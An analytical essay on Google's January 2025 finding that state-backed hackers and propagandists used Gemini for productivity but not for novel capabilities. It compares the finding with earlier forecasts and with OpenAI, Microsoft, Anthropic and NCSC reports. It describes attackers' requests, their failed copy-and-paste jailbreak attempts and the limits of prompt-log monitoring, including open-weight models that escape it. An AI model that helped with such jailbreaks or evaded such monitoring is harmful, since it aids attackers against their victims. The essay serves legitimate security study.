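# Google's January 2025 finding that Gemini made attackers more productive but gave them no new capabilities

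## Before 2025: what was predicted about AI, hacking and propaganda

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) examines how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini, the company's AI chatbot. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and propaganda networks, wrote it. GTIG combines Google's Threat Analysis Group with Mandiant Intelligence, part of a security firm that Google had bought. GTIG concluded that AI was making the hackers and propagandists more productive, but saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. It changed that assessment in November 2025, when it reported new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations (Google, 2025).

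By January 2025, researchers, officials and executives had been forecasting AI-enabled attacks for about seven years. Many expected AI to help attackers do familiar things faster and in larger numbers, while some expected attacks that nobody could have carried out before. Many well-written scam emails would support the first forecast without testing the second, so it matters which one each forecaster made, and by what date.

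### Basic terms

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out hacking, fraud or deceptive influence campaigns. GTIG uses the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for government-backed hacking, including espionage and destructive attacks on networks. An information operation (IO) is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence an online audience, for example by using fake accounts to pose as ordinary citizens.

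Analysts call the usual stages of a network intrusion the attack lifecycle, and GTIG's version has seven. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code (weaponization), gets it to the victim, often by email (delivery), and uses a flaw in the victim's software to run it (exploitation). The attacker then plants a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel for sending it instructions (command and control), and steals data or causes damage (actions on objectives). Many attacks rely on flaws that the software's vendor has already fixed but the victim has not yet patched. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first exploits it.

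Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with other tools. A chatbot that explains a published flaw therefore gives little uplift to someone who could have found the same explanation with a search engine.

A productivity gain means doing a known task faster, more cheaply or in greater volume. For example, a fraudster who wants to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords can use a chatbot to draft a hundred fluent emails in an afternoon instead of a week. A novel capability means being able to do something attackers could not do before, or using a technique that depends on AI. Phoning the accounts department in a convincing copy of the finance director's voice to ask for a transfer is closer to a novel capability, since very few people can imitate a stranger's voice on demand. The boundary is not always clear. A chatbot gives a fraudster who speaks no English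 a new ability to write it fluently, but other fraudsters could already do so.

### Forecasts about hacking

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) contains both kinds of forecast. It was an early and wide-ranging survey by 26 researchers from universities, AI laboratories and civil-society groups. It covered only technology that already existed or was "plausible in the next 5 years", so its forecasts extend to early 2023.

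The forecast of more and faster attacks is based on the labour that spear phishing requires. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person, works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour, because someone has to pick the target, study the target's contacts and write something plausible. Attackers therefore reserve it for valuable victims. If software does the research and the writing, each attack takes less labour, so more attackers can use the method and more people become worth attacking. Spear phishing on a mass scale, or by people who do not speak their victims' language, would fulfil this forecast.

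"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted new attacks, including impersonation with synthetic voices, automated hacking of software flaws, and malware that acts sensibly on machines its operators cannot reach. It said its scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some might not be possible within five years, so the report is not refuted if a scenario had not happened by 2023.

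Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack when they wrote. They cited a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% expected AI to be used for attacks within 12 months. They also noted that a successful phishing email rarely shows whether a person, a simple script or an AI system wrote it, a difficulty that has persisted since.

Forecasts became more specific and more dramatic after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In January 2023 the security vendor BlackBerry surveyed 1,500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in North America, Britain and Australia. *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) reported that 51% expected a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" within a year and 78% within two. The two years ended in January 2025, the month of Google's study.

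It is unclear what would have confirmed the prediction, because "credited" could cover anything from one phishing email drafted with the chatbot to malware that the chatbot designed. The respondents' most common worry, at 53%, was simply more believable phishing. BlackBerry sold AI-based defences, and its chief technology officer used the results to recommend them.

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, made a much stronger claim in May 2023. He told a business audience that AI systems would be able to find zero-day exploits, "not today, but reasonably soon", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people*. Schmidt was predicting a new capability rather than a greater volume of activity. His forecast gives no specific date, but it would be easy to recognise as fulfilled once an AI system found an exploitable flaw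 that the vendor did not know about.

The most carefully stated forecast came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covers two years and uses probability terms, such as "almost certainly" and "realistic possibility", that each correspond to a fixed range of likelihood. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. It expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing methods, and thought more advanced uses of AI unlikely before then.

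The NCSC also broke its forecast down by attacker and by task, on a scale that runs from minimal uplift through moderate uplift and uplift to significant uplift:

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
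| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after entry | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The largest expected gain is for novices writing deceptive messages, and the smallest gains are in the part of an intrusion that takes the most hands-on skill. The malware row is harder to interpret, because the NCSC expected any uplift there to go mainly to attackers who were already capable, yet its table gives novices more than organised criminals. Perhaps the agency meant tools that skilled groups build and sell, which it predicted elsewhere in the assessment. It left open the possibility that the strongest states would gain something closer to a novel capability. A government with enough malware might train a model on it and generate new malware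 that current security filters miss.

The NCSC's forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during the period. The NCSC warned that a breakthrough could change the outlook, particularly for malware and zero-day exploits. It named increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations as the sign that attackers were succeeding with AI. This is a weak test because attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a growing criminal market in ready-made tools.

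### Forecasts about propaganda

Deceptive influence campaigns need text, pictures, accounts to post them and an audience that pays attention. Language models most directly affect the text. In January 2023, after a workshop with 30 specialists, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown University examined the consequences in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*.

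Most of the changes they listed would make propaganda cheaper or increase its scale. Cheaper text would draw in more propagandists, favour firms that run campaigns for hire, and make large campaigns easier to produce. Messages would become more persuasive where the propagandist did not know the audience's language or culture. Campaigns would also be harder to discover, because investigators often find them by spotting the same paragraph copied across many accounts, and a model can word every post differently. Under a separate heading, "novel tactics", they listed personalised content generated in real time, such as a chatbot that argues with one target at a time.

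Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that propagandists would find language models useful, but said it was unclear exactly how they would use them, and gave no date by which this would happen. A single campaign that saved labour with a model would confirm that judgment. Confirming the novel tactic, one-on-one persuasion by chatbot, would require a confirmed campaign that used it.

Public warnings were blunter and centred on the 2024 elections. In June 2023 Schmidt said they "are going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting users from AI fakes and were shrinking the teams responsible (Fox Business, *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*). By October, as summarised in the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he expected the elections in India, the United States and Europe to be awash with fake AI-generated material. Counting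 fakes would roughly test the October prediction but would not settle whether an election was a mess.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress in 2023 that he was "nervous" about the threat to election integrity. The Independent's *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns* paraphrases his concern as being that AI could spread disinformation in ways that had never been possible. In that paraphrase, he was predicting a new capability.

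In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the following two years. It predicted "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". It based the ranking on the views of nearly 1,500 experts, policymakers and business leaders, and attributed the top place partly to the spread of increasingly sophisticated technology. Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan, the consultancy that co-produced the ranking, said that AI could be used to sway voters on a mass scale "in a way that we haven't seen before", CNBC Africa reported.

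The ranking is hard to score as a forecast because it records how worried respondents were about false information compared with extreme weather and other dangers, not how likely AI was to change the result of any vote. It also covers false information from every source, including people.

### What AI companies had observed by the end of 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed how five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft had identified the online infrastructure of groups it already tracked and passed the details to OpenAI, which looked for the same users on its service. This method could find only hackers who were already known, and Microsoft presented the five groups as a sample.

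The details in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) are mundane:

- Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar, and asked for help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked up think tanks and experts on the country and drafted text that it probably meant for spear phishing. It also asked about a Microsoft flaw that was already public.
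- Crimson Sandstorm, which analysts link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. It also sought ways to disable antivirus software.
- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, worked on scripts, translations and material for deceiving targets.
- Salmon Typhoon, also from China, used the models much like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code with a potentially malicious purpose.

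Microsoft described this as the use of AI as "another productivity tool". The two companies had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" AI-enabled techniques, and had found no significant attack that used the models they monitored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) also cited earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4, then the company's leading model, offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools without AI already allowed. These tests are better evidence of capability than the usage records alone, since hackers may ask a model for less than it could give them, but they cover only GPT-4.

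OpenAI reached much the same view eight months later, with more cases. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published in October, reports that the company had disrupted more than 20 hacking, propaganda and other deceptive operations since the start of the year. OpenAI had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating substantially new malware or building viral audiences.

CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had attacked industrial equipment, including water systems. Its members asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial controllers and for help with scripts that search for vulnerable systems. OpenAI noted that attackers would once have used a search engine to find much of this information. SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, asked about known software flaws and about email themes that would interest government employees. It also sent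 spear-phishing emails to OpenAI staff, but ordinary email security stopped them before they reached corporate inboxes. OpenAI learned of both groups from outside tips, which suggests that its own monitoring could miss others.

Evidence from 2024 suggested that propagandists used AI widely but reached small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five campaigns that had used the company's models without meaningfully increasing their reach. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had found AI-generated images, video and text in several networks it removed, but said this had not affected its ability to disrupt them.

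OpenAI's October figures are more relevant to the election forecasts. It had disrupted four networks that produced at least some election content, and only one, in Rwanda, dealt only with elections. An Iranian operation wrote articles and comments about the US election alongside material on Gaza and Scottish independence. An Israeli company generated comments on the Indian election, and OpenAI cut it off in less than 24 hours. A network that focused mainly on Azerbaijan also commented on the European Parliament elections in France.

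Most posts that OpenAI traced to the Rwandan, Iranian and Azerbaijan-focused networks received few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed all four networks in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution of how far a covert campaign spreads. The deception in the case studies that got the most attention on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

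These results count against the idea that access to a language model was enough to win a propagandist a large audience. They are weaker evidence about Schmidt's forecast of elections full of fakes. OpenAI could see only the networks it had caught using its own models, so its count leaves out images, voices and videos made with other companies' tools. It measured engagement, not whether anyone changed their vote. It also published in October, a few weeks before the US election.

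## January 2025: what Google examined and what it found

Google published the Gemini study on 29 January 2025, with recommendations for policymakers and an essay on national security, according to its *AI and security* (2025). Google did the research over the course of 2024, a company spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

GTIG said it did the study because most discussion of attackers and AI rested on theoretical research. Such research can show what a chatbot might do for an attacker, but Google had records of what known attackers had typed into Gemini.

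### How GTIG found and read the prompts

GTIG started with government-backed groups it was already tracking. It tracks these groups and the infrastructure they use, such as servers, through technical signals that it does not list. It matched those signals to activity on Google's services and found the groups' use of the Gemini web app. Its analysts then reviewed the prompts, with the help of a language model, to learn how the groups were using AI in their operations and whether any of that use was a new or unique AI-enabled technique for attack or abuse.

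GTIG started its search with users rather than the wording of their prompts, so it found requests that would look innocent coming from anyone else. A question about average salaries, for example, was significant only because GTIG knew who was asking.

Google published counts of groups and shares of use, but no total number of prompts. It reported that one group accounted for "over 30%" of Iranian hackers' use, which could mean a few hundred prompts or many thousands.

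GTIG also distinguished between two ways of attacking with a language model. An attacker can use the model as an assistant that writes code or phishing emails, or can instruct a model or an AI agent to carry out the harmful action itself, such as finding private data and sending it out. (An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little or no human direction.) In the "overwhelming majority" of what GTIG saw, attackers used Gemini as an assistant.

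### What hacking groups used Gemini for

GTIG found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini. It gives counts for four of those countries: over 20 groups from China, over 10 from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. These add up to more than 40 groups, the number in SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, so the total for all countries must be higher. Iranian groups used Gemini the most, although there were fewer of them than Chinese groups.

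APT42, an Iranian group, accounted for over 30% of Iranian hackers' use of Gemini. It looked up individual defence and policy experts, generated phishing material with cybersecurity themes, tailored text to a US defence organisation and asked for translations into fluent English. It also asked for a list of critical software flaws from 2023 and for help with training material on how offensive security teams can use AI. Google writes in its summary that APT42 focused on phishing campaigns, but in its detailed findings it writes that most of the group's efforts went into researching publicly known flaws. Other Iranian hackers asked about F-35 fighter jets and about jamming satellite signals.

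GTIG compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. One group asked how to sign a plug-in for Microsoft Outlook and install it silently on every computer in a network, how to read Windows event logs remotely, and how to find the network addresses of administrators. A company's own IT staff might ask all of these questions, but an intruder could use the answers to spread through the network and choose which machines to attack next. Another request, for help reverse engineering the security product Carbon Black, failed.

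One North Korean group used Gemini to draft cover letters and work proposals from job descriptions, and asked it about salaries and about jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG judged that this was probably part of a scheme in which thousands of North Korean IT workers take jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. Google says the scheme has affected hundreds of US-based companies.

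Russian hackers used Gemini very little, and most of what they did with it appeared harmless. One group asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code, and understanding how a piece of public malicious code worked. GTIG did not know why Russian use was so low. It suggested that the groups might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian tools, or running models on their own machines, or that they might prefer another Western chatbot. Any of these would explain the low use of Gemini without implying that the groups used little AI.

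### Why GTIG classed this as productivity

The North Korean requests best illustrate GTIG's reasoning because they cover most of the attack lifecycle. But they came from several groups, and GTIG does not follow any one intrusion from beginning to end.

One group used Gemini for reconnaissance, asking about companies in various industries and regions. Some of its questions were about organisations it had already tried to attack with phishing and malware. North Korean hackers also asked about nuclear power plants in South Korea, including their locations and security status. Gemini replied with public information that was easy to find with an online search.

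One group preparing malicious code asked Gemini for a program that records from a webcam. Gemini wrote several versions, and the group kept asking, which GTIG thought might be a sign of frustration with the answers. Another group wanted code that detects virtual machines, the simulated computers in which security analysts can open suspicious files safely. Malware that recognises a virtual machine can stay inactive and look harmless. Gemini supplied snippets that performed simple checks.

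North Korean hackers researched advanced ways of phishing Gmail users for the delivery stage of an attack. Attackers who get inside a computer usually want passwords that open up more of the network. The group interested in virtual machines asked whether Mimikatz, a well-known public tool for extracting passwords, could obtain a system password on Windows 11. Hackers asked for scripts to steal data from Gmail accounts they had already compromised, the final stage of an attack. Google says attempts to use Gemini against Google products, including Gmail, were unsuccessful.

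A competent programmer could have found or written everything Gemini supplied without AI, only more slowly. Sandra Joyce, the vice president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, made the same argument a few months later. Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google saw "existing attack phases being made more efficient". GTIG also told TechTarget in a statement that the hackers were researching published techniques for avoiding detection, moving through networks and gaining higher access rights. The software flaws they researched were also already public. Lazzaro (2025) wrote in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*, a summary for Fortune, that Google had not observed the groups using AI to discover new vulnerabilities.

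GTIG inferred the productivity gain from the kind of help the hackers sought and received. It gave no estimate of hours saved or extra attacks launched.

### Refusals and failed jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do something its developer trained it to avoid. GTIG saw only a handful of jailbreak attempts, which took little effort and all failed. Some attackers copied prompts posted online and added a short request at the end, such as one for ransomware. Others reworded a request or sent it again unchanged.

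One group got Gemini to write a script that converts data from one format to another, but Gemini refused to provide the same code in a different scripting language. The group then tried another public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding a website with traffic, but gave up when Gemini refused again. APT41, a Chinese group, asked Gemini about the system it was running on, including its network address, and received only general public information.

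Google wrote that Gemini produced no malware and nothing else that an attacker could plausibly have used successfully. That sentence comes from a passage about attempts to abuse Google's products. It seems unlikely to apply to the whole study, because the study also reports that APT42 used Gemini to create material for phishing campaigns.

Refusals also have a limited effect when a request looks ordinary. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that code for reading Windows event logs is not inherently malicious. Attackers can get a lot of code like that without triggering the model's safeguards, and use it to speed up their operations.

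### The evidence on criminals

The study has a short box on financially motivated criminals, based on posts GTIG read on underground forums in 2023 and 2024 rather than on Gemini prompts. GTIG found a growing market in language models without the usual safeguards. Sellers on the messaging service Telegram advertised FraudGPT as having no limitations. WormGPT was an "uncensored" model that could supposedly write malware. GTIG reports no tests of either product, so the box is better evidence of demand than of what the tools could do.

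The box also covers business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. GTIG had evidence that criminals used manipulated video and voice recordings in these scams, and it cited press reports that some used WormGPT to write more persuasive messages. GTIG does not discuss whether imitating a real person's voice should count as a novel capability. Its main conclusion is about how state-backed groups used a chatbot.

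### What propagandists used Gemini for

Iran was also the heaviest user among information operations. GTIG found eight Iranian influence groups on Gemini, and they accounted for three quarters of all prompts from these operations. They used Gemini to translate news-like articles, explain what particular phrases meant in context, and make their text sound like a native English speaker's. They also asked it to rewrite existing text about immigration and crime in a chosen style, and to write headlines that would rank well in search engines. One request was for a report critical of Bahrain.

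GTIG found three Chinese influence groups using Gemini. DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China network and the most prolific influence operation GTIG tracks, accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese activity. It used Gemini mostly for general research, on subjects ranging from the features of social media platforms to politics in the United States and Taiwan. It asked Gemini to write articles or other content on specific topics only a few times.

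DRAGONBRIDGE had been more ambitious with other AI tools. As early as 2022, it used a commercial service to make YouTube videos with AI-generated news presenters, and it was still using AI-generated video in 2024. Google says the videos did not lead to "significantly higher engagement from real viewers".

This is the study's only evidence about how audiences responded, and it comes from outside Gemini. It matches what OpenAI saw in 2024, when most posts from the propaganda networks it disrupted got little or no response. But Google gives no viewing figures and says it terminated the channels as soon as it discovered them, so some of the videos may have failed because Google removed them rather than because viewers found them unconvincing.

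Four Russian influence groups used Gemini, mainly for research, translation and writing. Half of the Russian activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which GTIG connects to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40% came from people associated with organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin had controlled. The groups used Gemini to plan social media campaigns and rewrite headlines to attract attention.

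They also asked about tools for building chatbots and working with language models. GTIG thought they might want to develop AI on infrastructure they controlled, where Google presumably could not watch them. Another pro-Russian operation, CopyCop, probably generated articles with language models in 2024. Some stories on its fake news sites contained traces of instructions to rewrite genuine reporting to fit a particular political perspective.

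Most of these uses fit the 2023 prediction by Goldstein and colleagues that propaganda would become cheaper and more fluent. None of GTIG's examples involves the new tactic those researchers described, in which a chatbot argues with one target at a time.

### The verdict and the warning about agents

GTIG described both hackers and propagandists as "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It said AI allowed them to "move faster and at higher volume", and called AI a useful tool but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

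On the day the study came out, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, drew on it in *AI and the future of national security*. He wrote that "the defenders are still ahead — for now" and called for trade and export policies that would help American companies keep their lead in AI.

GTIG compared generative AI's usefulness to skilled attackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two tools that security professionals use to test defences by imitating attacks. Metasploit includes a large library of ready-made exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of particular software flaws. The user picks an exploit that fits the target, chooses what code should run if it works, and launches the attack, without having to write an exploit from scratch.

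Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that is especially useful after the initial break-in. MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as a full-featured tool for remote access. Criminals also use unlicensed copies. During a week of coordinated action in June 2024, police flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). Investigators had connected such copies to several ransomware cases.

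The comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike is a reason for concern, even if Gemini only makes attackers more productive. Attackers can manage without either tool, but both save a great deal of work, and criminals' use of Cobalt Strike became serious enough to prompt an international police operation.

GTIG expected AI to help less skilled attackers somewhat differently, by letting them learn, develop tools more quickly and adopt existing techniques. Productivity and capability are harder to separate for these attackers, because a well-known technique may be new to them.

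GTIG thought the language models of the time were unlikely "on their own" to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. But it noted that new models and agentic systems were appearing daily, and it expected the threat to change as attackers adopted them. The hackers in the study had mostly asked Gemini for one script or explanation at a time and done the rest themselves, but a capable agent could carry out whole stages of an intrusion for them.

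## Early 2025: how much the finding could show

GTIG found that the state-backed groups it tracked had not developed novel capabilities with Gemini. The much broader claim that AI gives attackers no novel capabilities follows only if GTIG was watching the right attackers and AI tools, and if a novel capability would have been visible in the prompts.

### Attackers and tools that Google could not see

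GTIG reviewed prompts only from groups it had already identified. If it did not link a group to the accounts and servers that group used, the group's prompts would have looked like any other customer's. Groups that hide well are probably more skilled than average, so the study may have missed some of the attackers most likely to try something new.

Records of real attackers' requests, however, have an advantage over laboratory tests. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that experiments in well-equipped laboratories are "a poor guide" to what criminals adopt. An attack that works in a laboratory may still cost a criminal more than an older tool that does the same job.

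A bigger problem is that the study covered only the Gemini web app, though Google knew that some groups used other AI products. APT43, a North Korean group, had visited image generators that make realistic portraits. It had also visited several public language-model tools, though GTIG could not establish why. The web app was also unlikely to show some of the more inventive uses of AI. For example, malware that queries a language model while it runs would connect through a programming interface, not a chat window. Google reported such malware in November 2025.

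Other companies' reports fill part of this gap. Microsoft and OpenAI had reached similar conclusions about hackers who used OpenAI's models. OpenAI judged, for example, that SweetSpecter could have found everything it gained from them in public sources. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told TechTarget that his company's findings closely matched Google's, and that it had not yet seen attackers use AI to create "sophisticated or previously unseen malware".

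But Google and OpenAI can only read the logs of models they host. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, which leaves no log with any company. Agreement between chatbot companies therefore doesn't show what attackers did with these models. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that open-weight models will defeat both refusals and monitoring in the long term.

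### Older models and refusals

AI models were improving quickly during the year that GTIG studied. *Strategic warning for AI risk*, published by Google's rival Anthropic, called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for hacking skills. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had started at about the level of a high-school student in exercises that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic still thought that its models did not substantially raise the risk to national security. GTIG did not break down its findings by month or by model, so they may mostly describe models that were already out of date when it published.

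The findings also describe attackers using Gemini with its safeguards on, which Google credited with restricting content that would have made them more capable. If Google is right, a model without such safeguards might have given the same attackers more help.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, produced better evidence on this point two months later, because they tested what a model could do instead of studying what attackers had asked of it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) starts from GTIG's catalogue of more than 12,000 real attempts, from over 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. That figure gives a rough idea of how much material GTIG had, but it is probably not a count of Gemini prompts, since the examples include business email compromise, which the January study covered from other evidence.

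Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to know where in an attack AI would have to save work to make a difference. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the work needed to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI. Preparing the malicious code took the most work, about 36% of the total on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19%.

The researchers then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges. The challenges were not public, so the model could not have memorised the answers, and it could run up to 30 commands on each. It solved 11:

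| Difficulty | What the challenge required | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Combining several insights, difficult even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6%). It often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations on a generic plan. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

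This suggests that GTIG saw nothing new partly because the model was not very good at hacking, and not only because it refused requests. However, the test covered one model working alone. The model might have solved more with better tools or more attempts, and a skilled hacker might accomplish more with it.

### What prompts leave out

Prompts show what attackers wanted, but rarely what they did with the answers. OpenAI found that attackers mostly used its models after obtaining accounts and internet access but before releasing finished posts or malware. GTIG did not report, for example, whether the phishing material that APT42 wrote with Gemini fooled anyone.

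*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2025) reported that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles attacking the United States. Mainstream news outlets in Latin America published them, which OpenAI had never seen a Chinese operation achieve before. The prompts alone would not have revealed this, because they would have looked like routine requests for articles.

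In GTIG's defence, it was asking whether attackers' techniques were new, and a new technique can often be recognised in logs even if the attack fails. For example, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that sold political influence to clients in several countries. It used Claude to write posts for more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic considered this the most novel misuse it had detected. It published the case in April 2025, less than three months after Google's study, so the claim that AI had given propagandists nothing new was doubtful by then.

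### Google's interest in the result

Google sells AI, and the finding suited its commercial interests. When Google used the finding to argue for favourable export policies, it also asked the US government to buy AI systems more quickly. Both requests are easier to grant if attackers have not yet gained much from AI.

But Google also sells security services, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the threat. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by attackers as a major phenomenon. It is hard to say which of Google's interests is stronger. Nobody outside the company can check the prompts, though it did publish some unflattering details, including that APT42 got phishing material from Gemini.

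Google revised its verdict in November 2025, which is some evidence that it was not simply protecting its AI business. However, above the summary of that update, Google invited readers to request a demonstration of its threat-intelligence service.

### How far a clean log should change someone's mind

The effect of these gaps is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

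Suppose someone thinks, before reading the study, that there is a 30% chance that the groups GTIG tracked got novel capabilities from Gemini. If the groups did, GTIG would probably notice, so the chance of it finding none is only 10%. If they did not, the chance of it finding none is 98%, and the other 2% is the chance that it mistakes an ordinary use for a new one.

In 1,000 cases that fit this description, the groups would get novel capabilities in 300, and GTIG would find nothing in 30 of those. In the other 700, the groups would get no novel capabilities, and GTIG would find nothing in 686. So GTIG would find nothing in 716 cases, including the 30 in which the groups got novel capabilities. Finding nothing lowers the probability that the groups got novel capabilities from 30% to about 4%.

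Now suppose the question is whether any attacker got novel capabilities from any AI. Most such cases would leave no trace in the Gemini logs, so GTIG might have an 80% chance of finding nothing even if an attacker did get them. Starting again from 30%, GTIG finds nothing in 240 of the 300 cases with novel capabilities and 686 of the 700 without, so the probability falls only to about 26%.

The broader question should start at a higher probability because it includes everything the narrower one covers. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 45%. A second company's clean log would not help much either if that company's view was equally limited. Two independent logs would lower a starting probability of 30% to about 22%.

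The result depends mainly on the 80%, the assumed share of attackers' AI use that Google could not see. Someone who thinks most serious attackers used Gemini would choose a lower figure and find the study more convincing.

### The British assessment of May 2025

Britain's NCSC had sources that Google lacked, including classified intelligence. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for tasks such as reconnaissance, writing basic malware and sorting through stolen data. As in its 2024 forecast, the NCSC expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more damaging by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

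The NCSC's judgment broadly supports GTIG's, and the agency has no commercial interest in a chatbot. But the NCSC also drew on public sources and did not publish its evidence, so its judgment may have rested partly on reports like Google's. It did not assess influence operations.

The NCSC also expected some attackers to gain much more than others. It thought it "highly likely" that AI would make skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own better at finding and exploiting zero-days. Their work would be the least visible in Gemini's logs. The NCSC considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, but warned that "technical surprise is likely".

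### When faster or cheaper becomes new

Even with perfect logs, GTIG would have had to decide what counts as a novel capability. It described AI as "a learning and productivity tool" for less skilled attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work for the same parent company, categorize AI's effects differently. They call it "capability uplift" when AI improves people's skills so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, and use "throughput uplift" only for greater speed and scale.

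In a case that Anthropic reported in April 2025, someone with limited coding skills used Claude to turn a simple script into a program with a graphical interface for producing malware that security software would not detect. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone deployed it. The case would count as a new capability when compared with what this person could do before, but not when compared with what skilled criminals could already do.

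Schneier has long argued that such changes add up to something new. In a 2021 report quoted in Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021), Schneier predicted that AI systems would find and exploit weaknesses at unprecedented speed and scale, and called this "a difference in kind". More recently, Schneier argued on Schneier on Security that AI gives dangerous skills to people who have not spent years learning them, years in which most people also absorb a profession's ethics.

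Lower costs can also lead to attacks that nobody previously bothered to carry out. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. As with spear phishing, criminals study only valuable targets closely because the work takes so much labour. A language model could do that work, which would make it profitable to blackmail ordinary people with their own secrets or to attack software with few users.

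Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with less than 5% false alarms. Without human help, a model also discovered that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which the conventional tool could not look for. Processing all the emails cost about $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or less than a dollar per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool.

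This does not contradict GTIG's finding, which was based on prompts from state-backed groups. Carlini and colleagues were writing about criminals who want money, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to help well-resourced states much.

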